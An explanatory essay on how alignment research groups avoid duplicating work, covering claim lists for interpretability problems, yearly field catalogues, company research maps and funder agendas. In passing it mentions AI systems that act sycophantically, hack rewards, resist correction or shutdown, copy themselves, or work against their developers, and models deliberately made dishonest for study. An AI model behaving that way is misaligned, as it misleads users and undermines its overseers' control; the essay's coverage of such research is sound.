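# How alignment research groups try to avoid duplicating each other's work

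## What duplicated effort is and why alignment research is prone to it

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Much of it targets specific failures, such as deception, sycophancy (dropping a correct answer because the user disagrees) and reward hacking (meeting the literal goal without doing what the user wanted).

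Alignment researchers are spread across many kinds of organisations. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have their own alignment teams, as do universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Mentorship programmes such as MATS and SPAR place newer researchers with established ones, usually for a few months, and some people work alone. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that technical AI safety, a slightly wider field than alignment, had about 600 full-time equivalents, up from 300 in 2022, and that another 500 did non-technical work. The estimate is more than a year old and probably low, because it rests on an incomplete list of organisations. When a reader named some that were missing, McAleese replied that the search hadn't found them. A researcher busy with a project will miss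 more of the field than someone trying to list all of it.

### Four things that people call duplication

Concurrent work is when two or more groups study the same question at the same time, as several did in 2025 with a training technique called inoculation prompting. Whether this wastes effort depends on how similar the studies are. Groups that use different models and methods usually learn more between them than any one would alone, but a second group that runs the same experiment on the same open model usually adds little.

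Rediscovery means finding a result that someone else already had, without knowing it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton distinguished near-simultaneous discoveries from cases where a scientist repeats a discovery that someone else made years before. If the earlier result was public, an afternoon of searching could have saved most of the work. If it was only in a company's internal documents, no search would have found it, and the second finder's paper is the first that anyone outside the company can use.

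In replication, a group deliberately repeats a known result to test it. This is a normal part of science, but it can be a poor use of time when nobody doubted the result or when nobody would act differently if the replication failed.

Many groups also write their own versions of the same experimental code. This is the most clearly wasteful of the four kinds of duplication. A second implementation sometimes exposes a bug in the first, but few groups write one for that reason.

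Duplicated effort, in the strict sense, is work that unintentionally repeats what another group has done or is doing and adds too little to justify doing it. Whether the work adds enough is hard to judge because that depends on what the group would have done instead.

### What an overlap costs

Some illustrative arithmetic helps; the numbers are invented. Suppose 30 groups each pick one project from a list of 100, independently and with no favourites. The chance that all 30 miss any given project is $0.99^{30}$, or about 0.74, so the expected number of distinct projects is

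$$100\,(1 - 0.99^{30}) \approx 26.$$

Only about four of the 30 attempts are surplus. Now let half the groups crowd into 5 fashionable projects while the other half spread over the remaining 95:

$$5\,(1 - 0.8^{15}) + 95\left(1 - (94/95)^{15}\right) \approx 4.8 + 13.9 \approx 19.$$

The surplus rises from four attempts to eleven. In this example, chance causes fairly little overlap, and fashion causes much more.

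Counting distinct projects overstates the damage, though, because a second attempt at the same project still has some value. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.3. The probability that at least one of two attempts succeeds is then $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, so the second group adds 0.21, compared with the 0.3 it would have added on an equally valuable untouched project. Duplication therefore loses 30% of the second group's potential contribution. The group should still choose the popular project if it is worth more than about 1.43 times as much as the best untouched one ($0.3/0.21$), which is plausible because some topics become fashionable because they matter.

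| How 30 groups choose | Distinct projects | Projects solved, at 0.3 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full coordination, one group per project | 30 | 9.0 |
| Independently and evenly among 100 | 26.0 | 8.6 |
| Half among 5 projects, half among the other 95 | 18.8 | 7.4 |

Crowding cuts the number of distinct projects by 28% compared with even picking, but the number of solved projects by only 14%.

This calculation leaves out the value of confirmation. The gap between 0.3 and 0.21 is 0.09, the probability that both groups succeed. The calculation treats the second success as waste, but that success gives the field a result that two groups reached separately. If a company might use the finding to decide whether a model is safe to release, that confirmation could easily be worth more than one extra solved project.

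However, assuming independence probably overstates how much the second attempt adds. Suppose the two groups share a method, the method is sound with probability 0.5, and an attempt with a sound method works 60% of the time. One attempt still succeeds with probability 0.3, but the probability that at least one of two succeeds is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.4^2) = 0.42$. The second attempt therefore adds 0.12, a little over half of what it would add if the attempts were independent.

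All of this also assumes that there are good projects no one has started, which seems to be true in alignment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them.

### Multiple discovery and the credit for being first

Duplicated effort in science is much older than AI. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) reversed the usual view by treating discoveries made by only one person as the ones that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples, the chemist Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings stayed unknown after his death until other people made them again. Merton hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples".

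Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* points out that lists of famous coincidences (a well-known one from 1922 has nearly 150) show that independent discovery is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tried to measure this across more than 40 million journal articles, counting papers as multiples when each independently displaced the same older reference in later citations. The results support Merton's core idea but not the Poisson distribution in his model, which is roughly what even, independent picking would produce. In the 30-group example, even picking would on average leave fewer than one project in 100 with three or more groups. Li and colleagues instead found a long tail, with some discoveries recurring far more often, which looks more like the crowded version of that example. These results call for some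 caution because two papers can displace the same reference without reporting the same finding.

Why do scientists not all crowd onto the most promising problem? The philosopher Philip Kitcher's answer was, roughly, ambition. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want the structure of a molecule and can use either X-ray crystallography or guesswork with tinker-toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance. So every chemist, reasoning perfectly well, chooses it, and if only the models could have worked, the community never gets its answer. Kitcher's simplest version gives each method $i$ a probability of delivering when $n$ people work on it,

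$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn}),$$

where $p_i$ is the method's prospect of success with unlimited staff and $k$ measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra short, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. A planner with $N$ people would then assign

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

of them to the better method and the rest to the other, so long as $\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 < kN$. To put invented numbers on it, take 30 people, prospects of 0.5 and 0.3, and $k = 0.5$. The planner splits them almost evenly and the community succeeds with probability 0.80. If all 30 take the better method, the probability is 0.50.

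Now suppose the chemists mainly want a prize for finding the structure, and that everyone on the winning method has the same chance of getting it. Each chemist then wants a high $p_i(n)/n$, which falls as more people join a method, so people move to the less crowded method until moving no longer helps them. With these numbers they settle at 19 and 11 without a planner, and the community's chance of finding the structure is again 0.80. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, made a related case for the convention that only the first discoverer gets the credit, arguing that it allocates resources among research programmes and works best where a second success adds little to the first.

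Kitcher also showed that this mechanism fails when a method needs a critical mass of people before it yields much. A researcher who switches to such a method alone gains nothing, so a large community stays stuck on the popular one. Kitcher's remedy was laboratory directors who can move several people at once. With such methods, a second group can also add more than the first. If a project saturates at four groups, under Kitcher's S-shaped formula the first group realises about 16% of the project's potential and the second adds another 34%. Limiting each project to one group would then be a bad plan, and some apparent crowding is just a field reaching the size it needs to be productive.

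The prize also steers people only if they know roughly who is working on what and can move. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that institutions, as well as this invisible hand, shape how effort is divided, and that training and recruitment are important because it is hard in practice to move scientists between methods.

### What raises and lowers the risk in alignment

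Alignment researchers often don't know who is working on what. Frontier labs keep some results internal, for commercial reasons or because a finding is dual-use, meaning it could also make AI systems more capable or easier to misuse. When a team doesn't publish, it gets no public credit for being first, and outsiders may work on a problem without knowing that the team has already solved it.

In the 30-group calculation, fashion causes the most duplication, and alignment research seems exposed to it. When a striking result comes out with public code and an open model, many people think of the same obvious next experiment in the same week. Short projects make this worse. Participants in a mentorship programme who need to finish something within a few months all have good reason to choose topics where the methods already work. Two such projects can start and end before either group has published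 anything the other could have found, although each duplication wastes months of work rather than years.

The field's small size helps limit duplication. In a field of several hundred people, a specialist can plausibly know most of the others working on the same narrow topic. This gets harder as the field grows. Going from 300 people to 600 roughly quadruples the number of pairs who might need to hear of each other, from about 45,000 to 180,000. Researchers also post unfinished results on the Alignment Forum, a public website for technical alignment discussion, and on the linked forum LessWrong, without waiting for a journal or conference. This shortens the time in which two groups can work unaware of each other, though it probably also spreads research fashions faster.

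### AI agents as researchers

AI agents now do part of the research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, cites OpenAI's November figures from *Research acceleration* (2026): agents there completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, and 79% of those that involved checking training runs. People still set the priorities, according to OpenAI's September report under the same main title. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time, in small open models. Each agent reads a shared literature survey, writes up a method, trains the model for about half an hour and posts its score and code to a common forum. Experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and on all seven the best agent method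 beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not iterate on their ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, against $150 for a researcher. The figure is $22 an hour, including training costs, in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, where nine agents worked in parallel on another alignment problem.

Chen and colleagues built the forum so that the agents would extend one another's work instead of duplicating it. On sycophancy, the agents achieved 23.3% of the possible safety improvement with the forum and 17.1% without it, though each figure comes from a single run. The forum did not lead the agents to try varied approaches. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods took the same basic approach, as did 95% on power seeking, in line with the dominant literature. This lack of variety did not visibly hurt results, since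 more varied ideas did not go with higher scores and starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help. However, these tasks had a clear score to improve, and diversity may matter more where no such score exists.

We can only infer how this affects duplication. A wasted attempt takes far fewer resources. Overlap probably becomes more common, because groups that give the same models the same papers will tend to get the same proposals back. A second result also confirms less for the same reason. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe even if no agent sabotages the work. Agreement between two agents with the same blind spot would do little to correct that error. Reading other groups' results, meanwhile, takes more work. *Automated alignment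 runs are hard to study*, a set of case studies from Arcadia Impact, describes runs that each produce a couple of hundred jargon-dense code submissions, from which researchers often come away with wrong impressions. A group may soon find it easier to repeat an experiment than to find out whether another group's agents have already run it.

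## A public list of 200 interpretability problems on which people could claim projects

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse engineer a trained neural network, which is a large stack of matrices, to work out what procedure it follows. At the end of 2022, Neel Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts listing questions that people new to the field could take on. Each of nine areas, such as small language models, image models and reinforcement learning, has its own post, with advice on how to get started.

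In March 2023 Jay Bailey, a reader of the series, put the problems into a single document, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. Bailey mainly wanted to let people scan the problems quickly and sort them by difficulty, but also to help them avoid duplicating work and find collaborators. The spreadsheet is therefore a claim list, a shared list where people mark which projects they are working on.

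### How the list worked

Each row has a problem, its number and a difficulty grade based on Nanda's rough guesses. An A problem should take a beginner with some preparation a few days to two weeks, a B problem at least several weeks, and a C problem perhaps two or three months. D problems are ambitious ideas that still need a lot of planning.

Two more columns help people coordinate. "Existing Work" is for finished posts and papers. "Currently Working On" is for drafts, brainstorms, and people who want to work on a problem but have produced nothing yet. People claimed a problem by leaving a comment on the sheet, which other readers could see immediately and Bailey then approved. Bailey asked people to date their claims so that readers could tell whether someone had expressed interest "yesterday or two years ago". Claims had no expiry date, so readers had to judge whether each one was still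 active.

### What people claimed

A saved copy of the spreadsheet covers 98 problems, numbered 1.1 to 4.4. It contains 18 claims, each on a different problem, counting any entry that states an intention to work on a problem or describes work under way. The copy collapses empty cells, so when a row has only one entry, its column has to be inferred from the wording. One of the 18 claims describes work without naming anyone, and a stricter count would exclude it.

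The claims date from 14 April 2023 to 15 May 2025. Nine are from 2023, five from 2024 and three from 2025, and one has no date.

| Difficulty | Problems | Claims | Problems with finished work listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Grades between A and C, including ranges such as B–C | 64 | 11 | 9 |
| C or harder | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 98 | 18 | 19 |

People claimed more than half of the easiest (A) problems and none of the hardest. Two newcomers would be most likely to duplicate each other's work on an A problem, where each would lose a week or two.

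Nine of the 18 claims have finished work listed beside them, but in at least four of those rows someone other than the claimant did the work, so the completion rate for claims is not one half. In another row, the link goes to a conceptual post that bears on the problem. One document, on how a model permutes lists, appears to be the claimant's own. Ten other problems have finished work and no claim. Some of the people who did that work may have had claims that were removed when they finished, but it seems more likely that most of them never made one.

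### Three people and one question about dropout

Problem 4.1 led to the best-documented overlap on the list. It concerns a toy model that squeezes a long list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

If $O$ is any rotation, replacing $W$ with $OW$ doesn't change the output, because $W^{T}O^{T}OW = W^{T}W$. Aligning features with individual hidden units therefore gives the model no advantage. Dropout, which randomly sets some hidden units to zero during training, might break this symmetry because it acts on units individually, and the problem is to find out whether it does.

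Someone claimed this problem on 14 April 2023. By 17 May a different person, Lewis Smith, had published an answer in *Dropout can create a privileged basis in the ReLU output model*. Smith worked in machine learning, had never posted on LessWrong, and had picked the question from Nanda's series while thinking of applying to a programme. Smith trained many copies of the model with two hidden units and plotted the direction of the longest feature vector in each. Without dropout, the directions spread evenly around a circle. When features were sparse, meaning few were active at once, low dropout rates pushed the directions away from the axes, while rates above about 50% pulled them onto the axes. With dense features, the effect was much weaker or absent.

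A third person had meanwhile applied dropout to the same layer of the same toy model at a hackathon. The write-up, *Superposition and Dropout*, examines whether dropout reduces superposition (a model representing more features than it has dimensions). It generally did, and the features also lined up with individual units. Smith also found that dropout tends to inhibit superposition. A commenter on Smith's post mentioned having done similar work and gave the same explanation as the hackathon write-up. With a dropout rate of $p$, a feature spread over $n$ units stays intact with probability only $(1-p)^n$, so spreading it out becomes risky.

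The claim on problem 4.1 did not prevent this overlap. Smith seems to have come to the problem through Nanda's posts, and the hackathon project started from the original research on superposition. But the overlap took little extra effort, since 4.1 is an A problem, and it was probably worthwhile. Two people with separate code agreed on the main results, and each also found something the other had not looked for. Smith mapped how the effect changes with the dropout rate. The hackathon project gave features unequal importance and found that dropout could then slightly encourage superposition when features were dense. The spreadsheet's entry for 4.1 lists Smith's answer but not the hackathon study.

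### Two versions of the list

Another contributor also rebuilt the list on Coda, an online document service, with filters and an extra column for people who wanted help. The spreadsheet's instructions recommend this version as nicer-looking, but people kept making claims on both. The Coda page, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 rows, many of them parts of a larger question. Its 12 claims date from 10 April 2023 to 18 April 2024, and five belong to the person who kept the page.

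On the 98 problems covered by both saved copies, people claimed 20 in all:

| Where the claim appears | Problems |
|---|---|
| Spreadsheet only | 13 |
| Coda page only | 2 |
| Both, same claimant | 4 |
| Both, different claimants | 1 |

Someone who checked only the Coda page would have missed the claims on 13 of the 20 problems. At least five of those 13 claims are older than the last claim on the Coda page, so they weren't all missed just because claims there stopped earlier.

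The problem with two claimants, 3.11, is to find out what happens when one model learns several arithmetic tasks that researchers already understand separately, including whether it learns the same circuits as models trained on each task alone. One person claimed it on the spreadsheet on 6 November 2023, planned to use five-digit addition and subtraction, and invited others to join. Another claimed it on the Coda page on 31 January 2024. Neither page mentions the claim on the other, so the second person could have looked up the problem on the Coda page, seen no one working on it and missed the first person's offer to collaborate.

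It is unclear whether the two duplicated each other's work, because the question leaves the choice of tasks open and neither page links to a finished result by either claimant. But the split certainly hid a possible collaborator, and finding collaborators was half of what Bailey wanted the list to help with.

### Why claims go stale

Claiming a project takes one comment and doesn't commit the claimant to anything. Some claimants were frank about this, including one who added that they were "not investigating very deeply". People who lose interest have no reason to come back and delete their entry, and anyone else who deletes it risks removing the claim on a project that is still active.

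Outdated claims build up quickly. If claims arrive at a steady rate over a period $A$, each claimant works for a time $T$, and nobody deletes anything, the share of visible claims still active at the end is $T/A$. Claims on the spreadsheet span 25 months, and three months of work per claim is generous given the difficulty grades, so about 12% should be active at the end. This matches the actual dates: on 15 May 2025, when the newest claim was added, two of the 17 dated claims were less than three months old. The median claim was about 18 months old.

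How should a reader treat a claim like that? In the earlier invented example, an attempt was worth 0.3 on an untouched project and 0.21 on one that another group was already working on. If a claim has a 12% chance of being live, the attempt is worth

$$0.88 \times 0.3 + 0.12 \times 0.21 \approx 0.289,$$

which is less than 4% below the value of an untouched project. Unless a claim is recent, then, a reader should more or less ignore it. Readers who take old claims at face value will pass over good problems that nobody is working on.

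The list also had little information about established groups. None of the 18 claims was identified as the project of an AI company or a safety nonprofit. One was for an introductory course and another for a bachelor's thesis. This is unsurprising, since the list was written for beginners and established teams had little to gain from registering. They could already talk to most of the people they might want to work with, and a public claim would reveal their plans to competitors. Newcomers could therefore use the list to learn what other newcomers were working on, but not what the groups most likely to finish first were doing.

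### The field moves on

Listed problems also go out of date. *A List of 45+ Mech Interp Project Ideas*, which Lee Sharkey published on 18 July 2024, describes projects that the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted done but could not take on itself. The post says Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field, but was by then more than a year and a half old, and that many of its ideas no longer reflected the frontier.

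Nanda agreed in the comments and said that a reader's suggestion to put a warning on the original posts seemed reasonable. The warning is dated 19 July, the day after Sharkey's post. In it, Nanda stops recommending the series as a reliable source of problems worth working on and notes that it doesn't discuss sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts.

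The spreadsheet's instructions have no such warning, and five of its 18 claims are dated after Nanda's note. The people who made those later claims may have known about the note and wanted practice anyway, but anyone who found the spreadsheet without going back to Nanda's introduction would not have seen the warning. The field also kept changing after the note. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a team that gave up ambitious reverse engineering for work it could test on safety problems in current models.

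Apollo's list has no claim column. Apollo names the staff member who proposed each idea and asks interested readers to get in touch. This probably works better than a claim column while the staff member answers messages, because they hear from everyone interested in the idea, can introduce those people to each other, and know when the idea is out of date. But nobody else can see who has asked about it.

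Publishing the list also revealed existing work. One idea was to check whether sparse autoencoders learn pairs of features pointing in opposite directions. A reader had looked at an autoencoder with 256,000 features, trained on GPT-4, and found only 286 that had a near-exact opposite. The same reader pointed out that their paper already had results on another question, how to initialise an autoencoder. Sharkey had also suggested applying the method throughout an older image model such as AlexNet or InceptionV1, and another reader replied that they had recently done this for every layer of InceptionV1. The comments alone therefore revealed three overlaps, with almost no effort from anyone who might otherwise have started those projects. A claim column would probably have missed them, because the work had already been done.

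### What newcomers got from it

There is a case for Nanda's list apart from its claim column. *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* argues that mechanistic interpretability became so popular partly because Nanda and others supplied plenty of concrete project ideas and introductory material, which many other areas of AI safety lacked. Smith's first post is one result. Another is *Experiments in Superposition*, in which Thaman, Rigg and colleagues report four projects inspired by the list. Nanda is among the people named on the write-up. One of the projects reproduces published results on how toy models compute with features in superposition, which is close to problem 4.2, and one of the authors had claimed that problem. So at least one claim probably led to finished work, although the spreadsheet lists none for 4.2.

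The claims also helped people contact others interested in the same problem. Eleven of the 18 include contact details, and in three the claimant wrote that they would like to collaborate. Even an old claim is somewhat useful, since a person who worked on a problem two years ago can still explain why they stopped.

Probably nobody was working on most of the 80 unclaimed problems, so they aren't evidence of duplication. If 60 people each picked one of the 339 problems at random, only about five pairs would pick the same one. The true number would be higher because people tend to choose the easy problems, but those overlaps are short. Many of the people involved also wanted to learn, and they could still do that by reproducing a known result.

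However, a list that spreads newcomers across 339 problems also draws them all into one subfield. If concrete lists did help make interpretability popular, they reduced crowding on individual problems but crowded more alignment researchers into interpretability.

The "Existing Work" column has aged much better than the other coordination column. A link to a finished post stays correct without maintenance and helps people avoid repeating the work. Lists without such a column can even lead people to repeat finished work. *A retrospective of Richard Ngo's 2022 list of Conceptual Alignment Research Projects* (2026) reviews 26 suggestions by Ngo, another alignment researcher, and concludes that some were arguably complete before he wrote them down. One was to mathematically compare two ways to train an agent, imitation and a form of reinforcement learning, but robotics researchers had already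 published extensively on this.

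## Research agendas and yearly catalogues of who is working on what

In alignment research, people mostly publish research agendas and catalogues of existing work separately. A research agenda sets out which problems someone thinks others should work on, and why. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, covers topics from evaluating AI systems to assessing the risk of losing control of them. A catalogue records what people are working on, whether or not its compiler thinks they should be.

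A catalogue can prevent overlap by showing a group that someone has already answered its question. An agenda can help earlier, by listing problems people wouldn't have thought of. In the 30-group example, an agenda might lead some groups to move from the five fashionable projects to the other 95.

Agendas and catalogues can also make overlap worse. If a catalogue lists twenty papers under one heading and two under another, the first looks like the safer place for a newcomer to start. If it labels a topic as neglected, all its readers learn about the same gap at once. An agenda that marks favourite problems has the same effect, because hundreds of people see them.

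How much duplication this causes depends on how broad the topic is. If $m$ groups pick at random among the $k$ projects that fit under a heading, the expected number of pairs working on the same project is

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2k}.$$

If ten groups each pick a project at random from the same 50, an average of 0.9 pairs of groups will pick the same project. If they pick from only five, the average rises to nine pairs. Broad headings are therefore fairly safe to advertise because they cover many projects, but they don't help a reader find out whether someone has already taken a particular one.

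### The shallow reviews

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third edition of a yearly catalogue. The compilers started the series in 2023 because most existing overviews of the field were out of date, and researchers had no shared picture of who was doing what or which projects had ended or just changed their names. The first edition covered anything the compilers had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on, and they warned readers to expect more than ten mistakes. By 2025 the stated aims included showing new researchers their options, helping people find someone to ask for the actual information, and keeping track of ideas that didn't work.

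Each entry in the catalogue covers a research agenda, a term used loosely here for a cluster of papers and people with similar methods or aims, rather than for a published statement. An entry typically has a short description, some names, funders, critiques, a rough headcount and a list of the year's outputs. The 2025 edition covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The compilers searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract. They also collected the papers of about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post on AI, which brought the total to more than 3,000 candidate links. A language model filtered and sorted the links, but it missed things systematically, so people went through them again by hand. The compilers asked ten friends to review the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew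 best.

Each entry in the catalogue took about two hours, up from about one in 2024. With roughly 70 agendas and 800 links, that is about ten minutes per link. This is enough time to record a paper and its general topic, but often not enough to notice that two papers report the same result in different vocabulary.

The catalogue had about 200 links in 2023 and 300 in 2024. Arb Research attributes the jump to 800 partly to growth in the field, which it puts at around 20% a year, and partly to looking harder. If the number of outputs also grew by 20%, the 2025 method would have found about 670 links in 2024, so the 2024 edition contained only about 45% of them. Suppose a reader of that edition thought there was a 30% chance that someone had already published on their question, and then found nothing listed. The chance should have fallen only to

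$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.55}{0.3 \times 0.55 + 0.7} \approx 0.19.$$

The actual coverage could be higher or lower, since outputs may grow faster than the number of people in the field and some links go to minor posts. Even so, a gap in the catalogue was a reason to search further and probably remains one. The compilers use only public information and leave out most material in shared documents and chat groups. They also try to include early-stage work that is hard to describe, but say they mostly fail.

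Errors in a catalogue can also hide work. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with a small alignment team, pointed out that the three papers in the company's 2025 entry had correct links but nonexistent titles, and that the critique listed beside them also appeared to be invented. Readers could have found the real papers through the links, but not by searching for the listed titles.

The catalogue is better at showing where people are concentrated. Arb Research estimates that the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has the equivalent of three full-time researchers, while capability evaluations have more than 100. The catalogue lists 57 outputs, including two duplicates, for red-teaming (attacking models to see how they fail) and three for tests of whether a model can copy itself. Shallow Review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025), a page on the catalogue's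 website, matches agendas to a list of core alignment problems. It puts 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and six under corrigibility, roughly the problem of building an AI that doesn't resist correction or shutdown.

These counts are a weak guide to duplication. The compilers guessed which problem each agenda would help with, and 24 groups could each work on something as broad as human values in a different way. But a newcomer with no strong preference might reasonably lean slightly towards corrigibility because of the counts.

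A yearly catalogue comes out too late to prevent most concurrent work. If a group starts a three-month project at a random time of year and publishes when it finishes, the catalogue lists the paper six months later on average, nine months after the work began. By then a second group with the same idea has probably finished too. The names in each entry can help sooner, because readers can ask those people what they're working on now. The comments can also help. After the 2024 edition, one researcher commented with a new name for their agenda, which they hadn't published anywhere else, and corrected the estimate of its size.

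As of early December 2026, the 2025 edition is the latest. One of the compilers wrote in its comments that they were considering replacing the annual review with a real-time one. They also expect the field to outgrow a manual list, even with help from language models. A continuously updated version would remove much of the delay, but the compilers would still have to wait for people to publish.

### A map of three companies' papers

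Funders also want to know what safety research AI companies will do anyway. Delaney, Guest and Williams, researchers at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to answer this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). One reason they gave for the project was that funders who ignore the companies' plans may fund duplicate work. They also suggested that funders might want to support different approaches from the companies, so that the field doesn't rely on one kind of safety measure.

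They collected papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there. They assigned each of the 80 papers to the approach that fitted best. Fifty were about either improving human feedback (31) or mechanistic interpretability (19). Two of the 11 approaches had no papers.

Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also considered what each company stood to gain in reputation, regulatory compliance and more useful products. They concluded that three areas had few or no papers and weak incentives for more. One was model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. The others were multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting, and safety by design, which looks for fundamentally safer ways to build AI than today's deep learning.

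The 2025 shallow review lets readers check these forecasts sixteen months after the data ended. The table also includes control, the other empty category, which covers ways to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its developers.

| Area | Papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Forecast | By November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | 1 | Unattractive to companies, though Anthropic might continue | Papers from Anthropic and OpenAI |
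| Multi-agent safety | 0 | More relevant, but barriers remain | Papers from Google DeepMind |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little growth | Little sign of change at the companies |
| Control | 0 | Growth if outsiders showed promise | Work at all three companies |

The least accurate forecast was that companies would neglect model organisms. Delaney and colleagues had reasoned that deliberately misaligned models could alarm the public, and that a company might be liable for dangers it had demonstrated itself. But Anthropic researchers later tested lie detectors on a varied set of models made dishonest for the purpose, and OpenAI researchers trained models on narrow sets of bad answers and studied why they then misbehaved much more widely. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* also lists model organisms among the research areas of Anthropic's 2026 fellowship for newer researchers. A funder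 who entered this area in late 2024 because companies were neglecting it would soon have found them working on it too.

Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, but they explained that this count understated the work being done. Google DeepMind had already built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between agents, but the search missed papers on such work because of their titles, their first authors or their absence from the company's website. The 2025 shallow review has a similar gap. Its multi-agent section includes *Virtual Agent Economies* and *Distributional AGI Safety*, both led by Nenad Tomašev of Google DeepMind, but neither is among the 14 outputs in the review's entry for the company. Someone who read only that entry would conclude that the company wasn't working on the subject.

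The forecast for safety by design has held up best, but the gap was only at three companies. Delaney and colleagues note that a UK government agency had already committed £59 million to one branch of it, which aims for AI systems with formal proofs that their risk is below some threshold. A philanthropist who funded that branch because safety by design was described as "neglected" could have duplicated the government's work.

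They expected the companies to take an interest in control if outsiders showed that it worked. By 2025, Arb Research listed all three among those working on it, and Anthropic had a control team.

Two of the three gaps had at least partly closed within sixteen months, as had an empty category that nobody had expected to stay empty. Grants often last longer than that. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, a call from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, offers money for projects of one to three years. A gap in a map can therefore close before a project meant to fill it is finished. The analysis of incentives is probably the part of the method most worth repeating, because it was right about control and, when it is wrong, it at least gives readers a reason they can dispute.

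### Who writes an agenda, and what stands behind it

In January 2025, Lee Sharkey and about 30 other researchers, from 18 research organisations in total, published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which has the same title as the Coda page. Apollo Research combined their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences. The current version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025.

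The paper reviews both progress and open problems, so a reader can learn what people have already published, but it doesn't list who is working on each problem now. Its co-authors included people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so together they probably knew a good deal about current work, and someone drafting a section could have asked another co-author whether a problem was still open. Readers benefit from any such conversations only where they changed the text.

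An agenda with many authors also takes time to produce. Between the preprint and the journal version, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which included at least two of the authors, announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading method in the field. The paper also came with no funding, so its authors could not stop several readers from choosing the same problem. Schmidt Sciences could do so later through its 2026 call, which offers up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in another.

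A lab writing an agenda for outsiders can draw on knowledge they don't have. In 2025 Anthropic's Alignment Science team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which Arb Research's review lists among the team's outputs for that year. The same review gives OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None", apart from one researcher's personal views, so even a partial list from a lab is useful. Anthropic's staff know which problems matter for its models and which ones they have already solved internally, and they can leave out the solved ones without revealing any results. But outsiders can't tell why a topic is missing. Anthropic may have finished the work, decided that it was unimportant, or kept it off the list because it was sensitive, and someone about to start on that topic would need to respond differently in each case.

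Anthropic's recommendations also don't show what it plans to work on itself. If it recommends a direction because the problem is important, its own staff may well be working on it too. An outsider is much less likely to duplicate their work if Anthropic recommends the direction because nobody there has time for it. Stating which reason applied to each direction would do more to prevent overlap than making the list longer.

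### Agendas with money attached

Unlike other agenda writers, funders can choose among the people who respond. This gives them some of the power of Kitcher's laboratory directors. A funder can turn down the fifth proposal for the same experiment, or fund five groups together if a method needs that many to produce anything.

The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, openly steered researchers toward some topics and away from others in its 2025 call for technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas. Its guide to those areas, *TAIS RFP* (2025), has stars beside the topics the funder most wanted and daggers beside those where it would set a high bar. The funder asked applicants considering several areas to avoid the daggers and ideally choose a star. Most agendas don't say which topics are already well covered or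 which the author thinks are less promising. A dagger doesn't show which of these reasons applies, but applicants learn of the high bar before they have spent months on a project.

The stars could themselves have drawn many applicants to the same idea. The funder limited the wasted effort by first asking for a 300-word expression of interest, so applicants with the same idea would each have lost a few hours. It also described the exercise as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for safety funding.

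The guide includes related work and example projects for each area, so it records published research but not projects under way. It is still online, with a note from Coefficient Giving that some of the content may be outdated. For later calls, the funder seems to need its own small, private survey of the field before it can write a good agenda. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes placements at the funder, mentions drafting a section of a future call, which usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outside people. Fellows may also assess how neglected a possible project is and interview experts about it.

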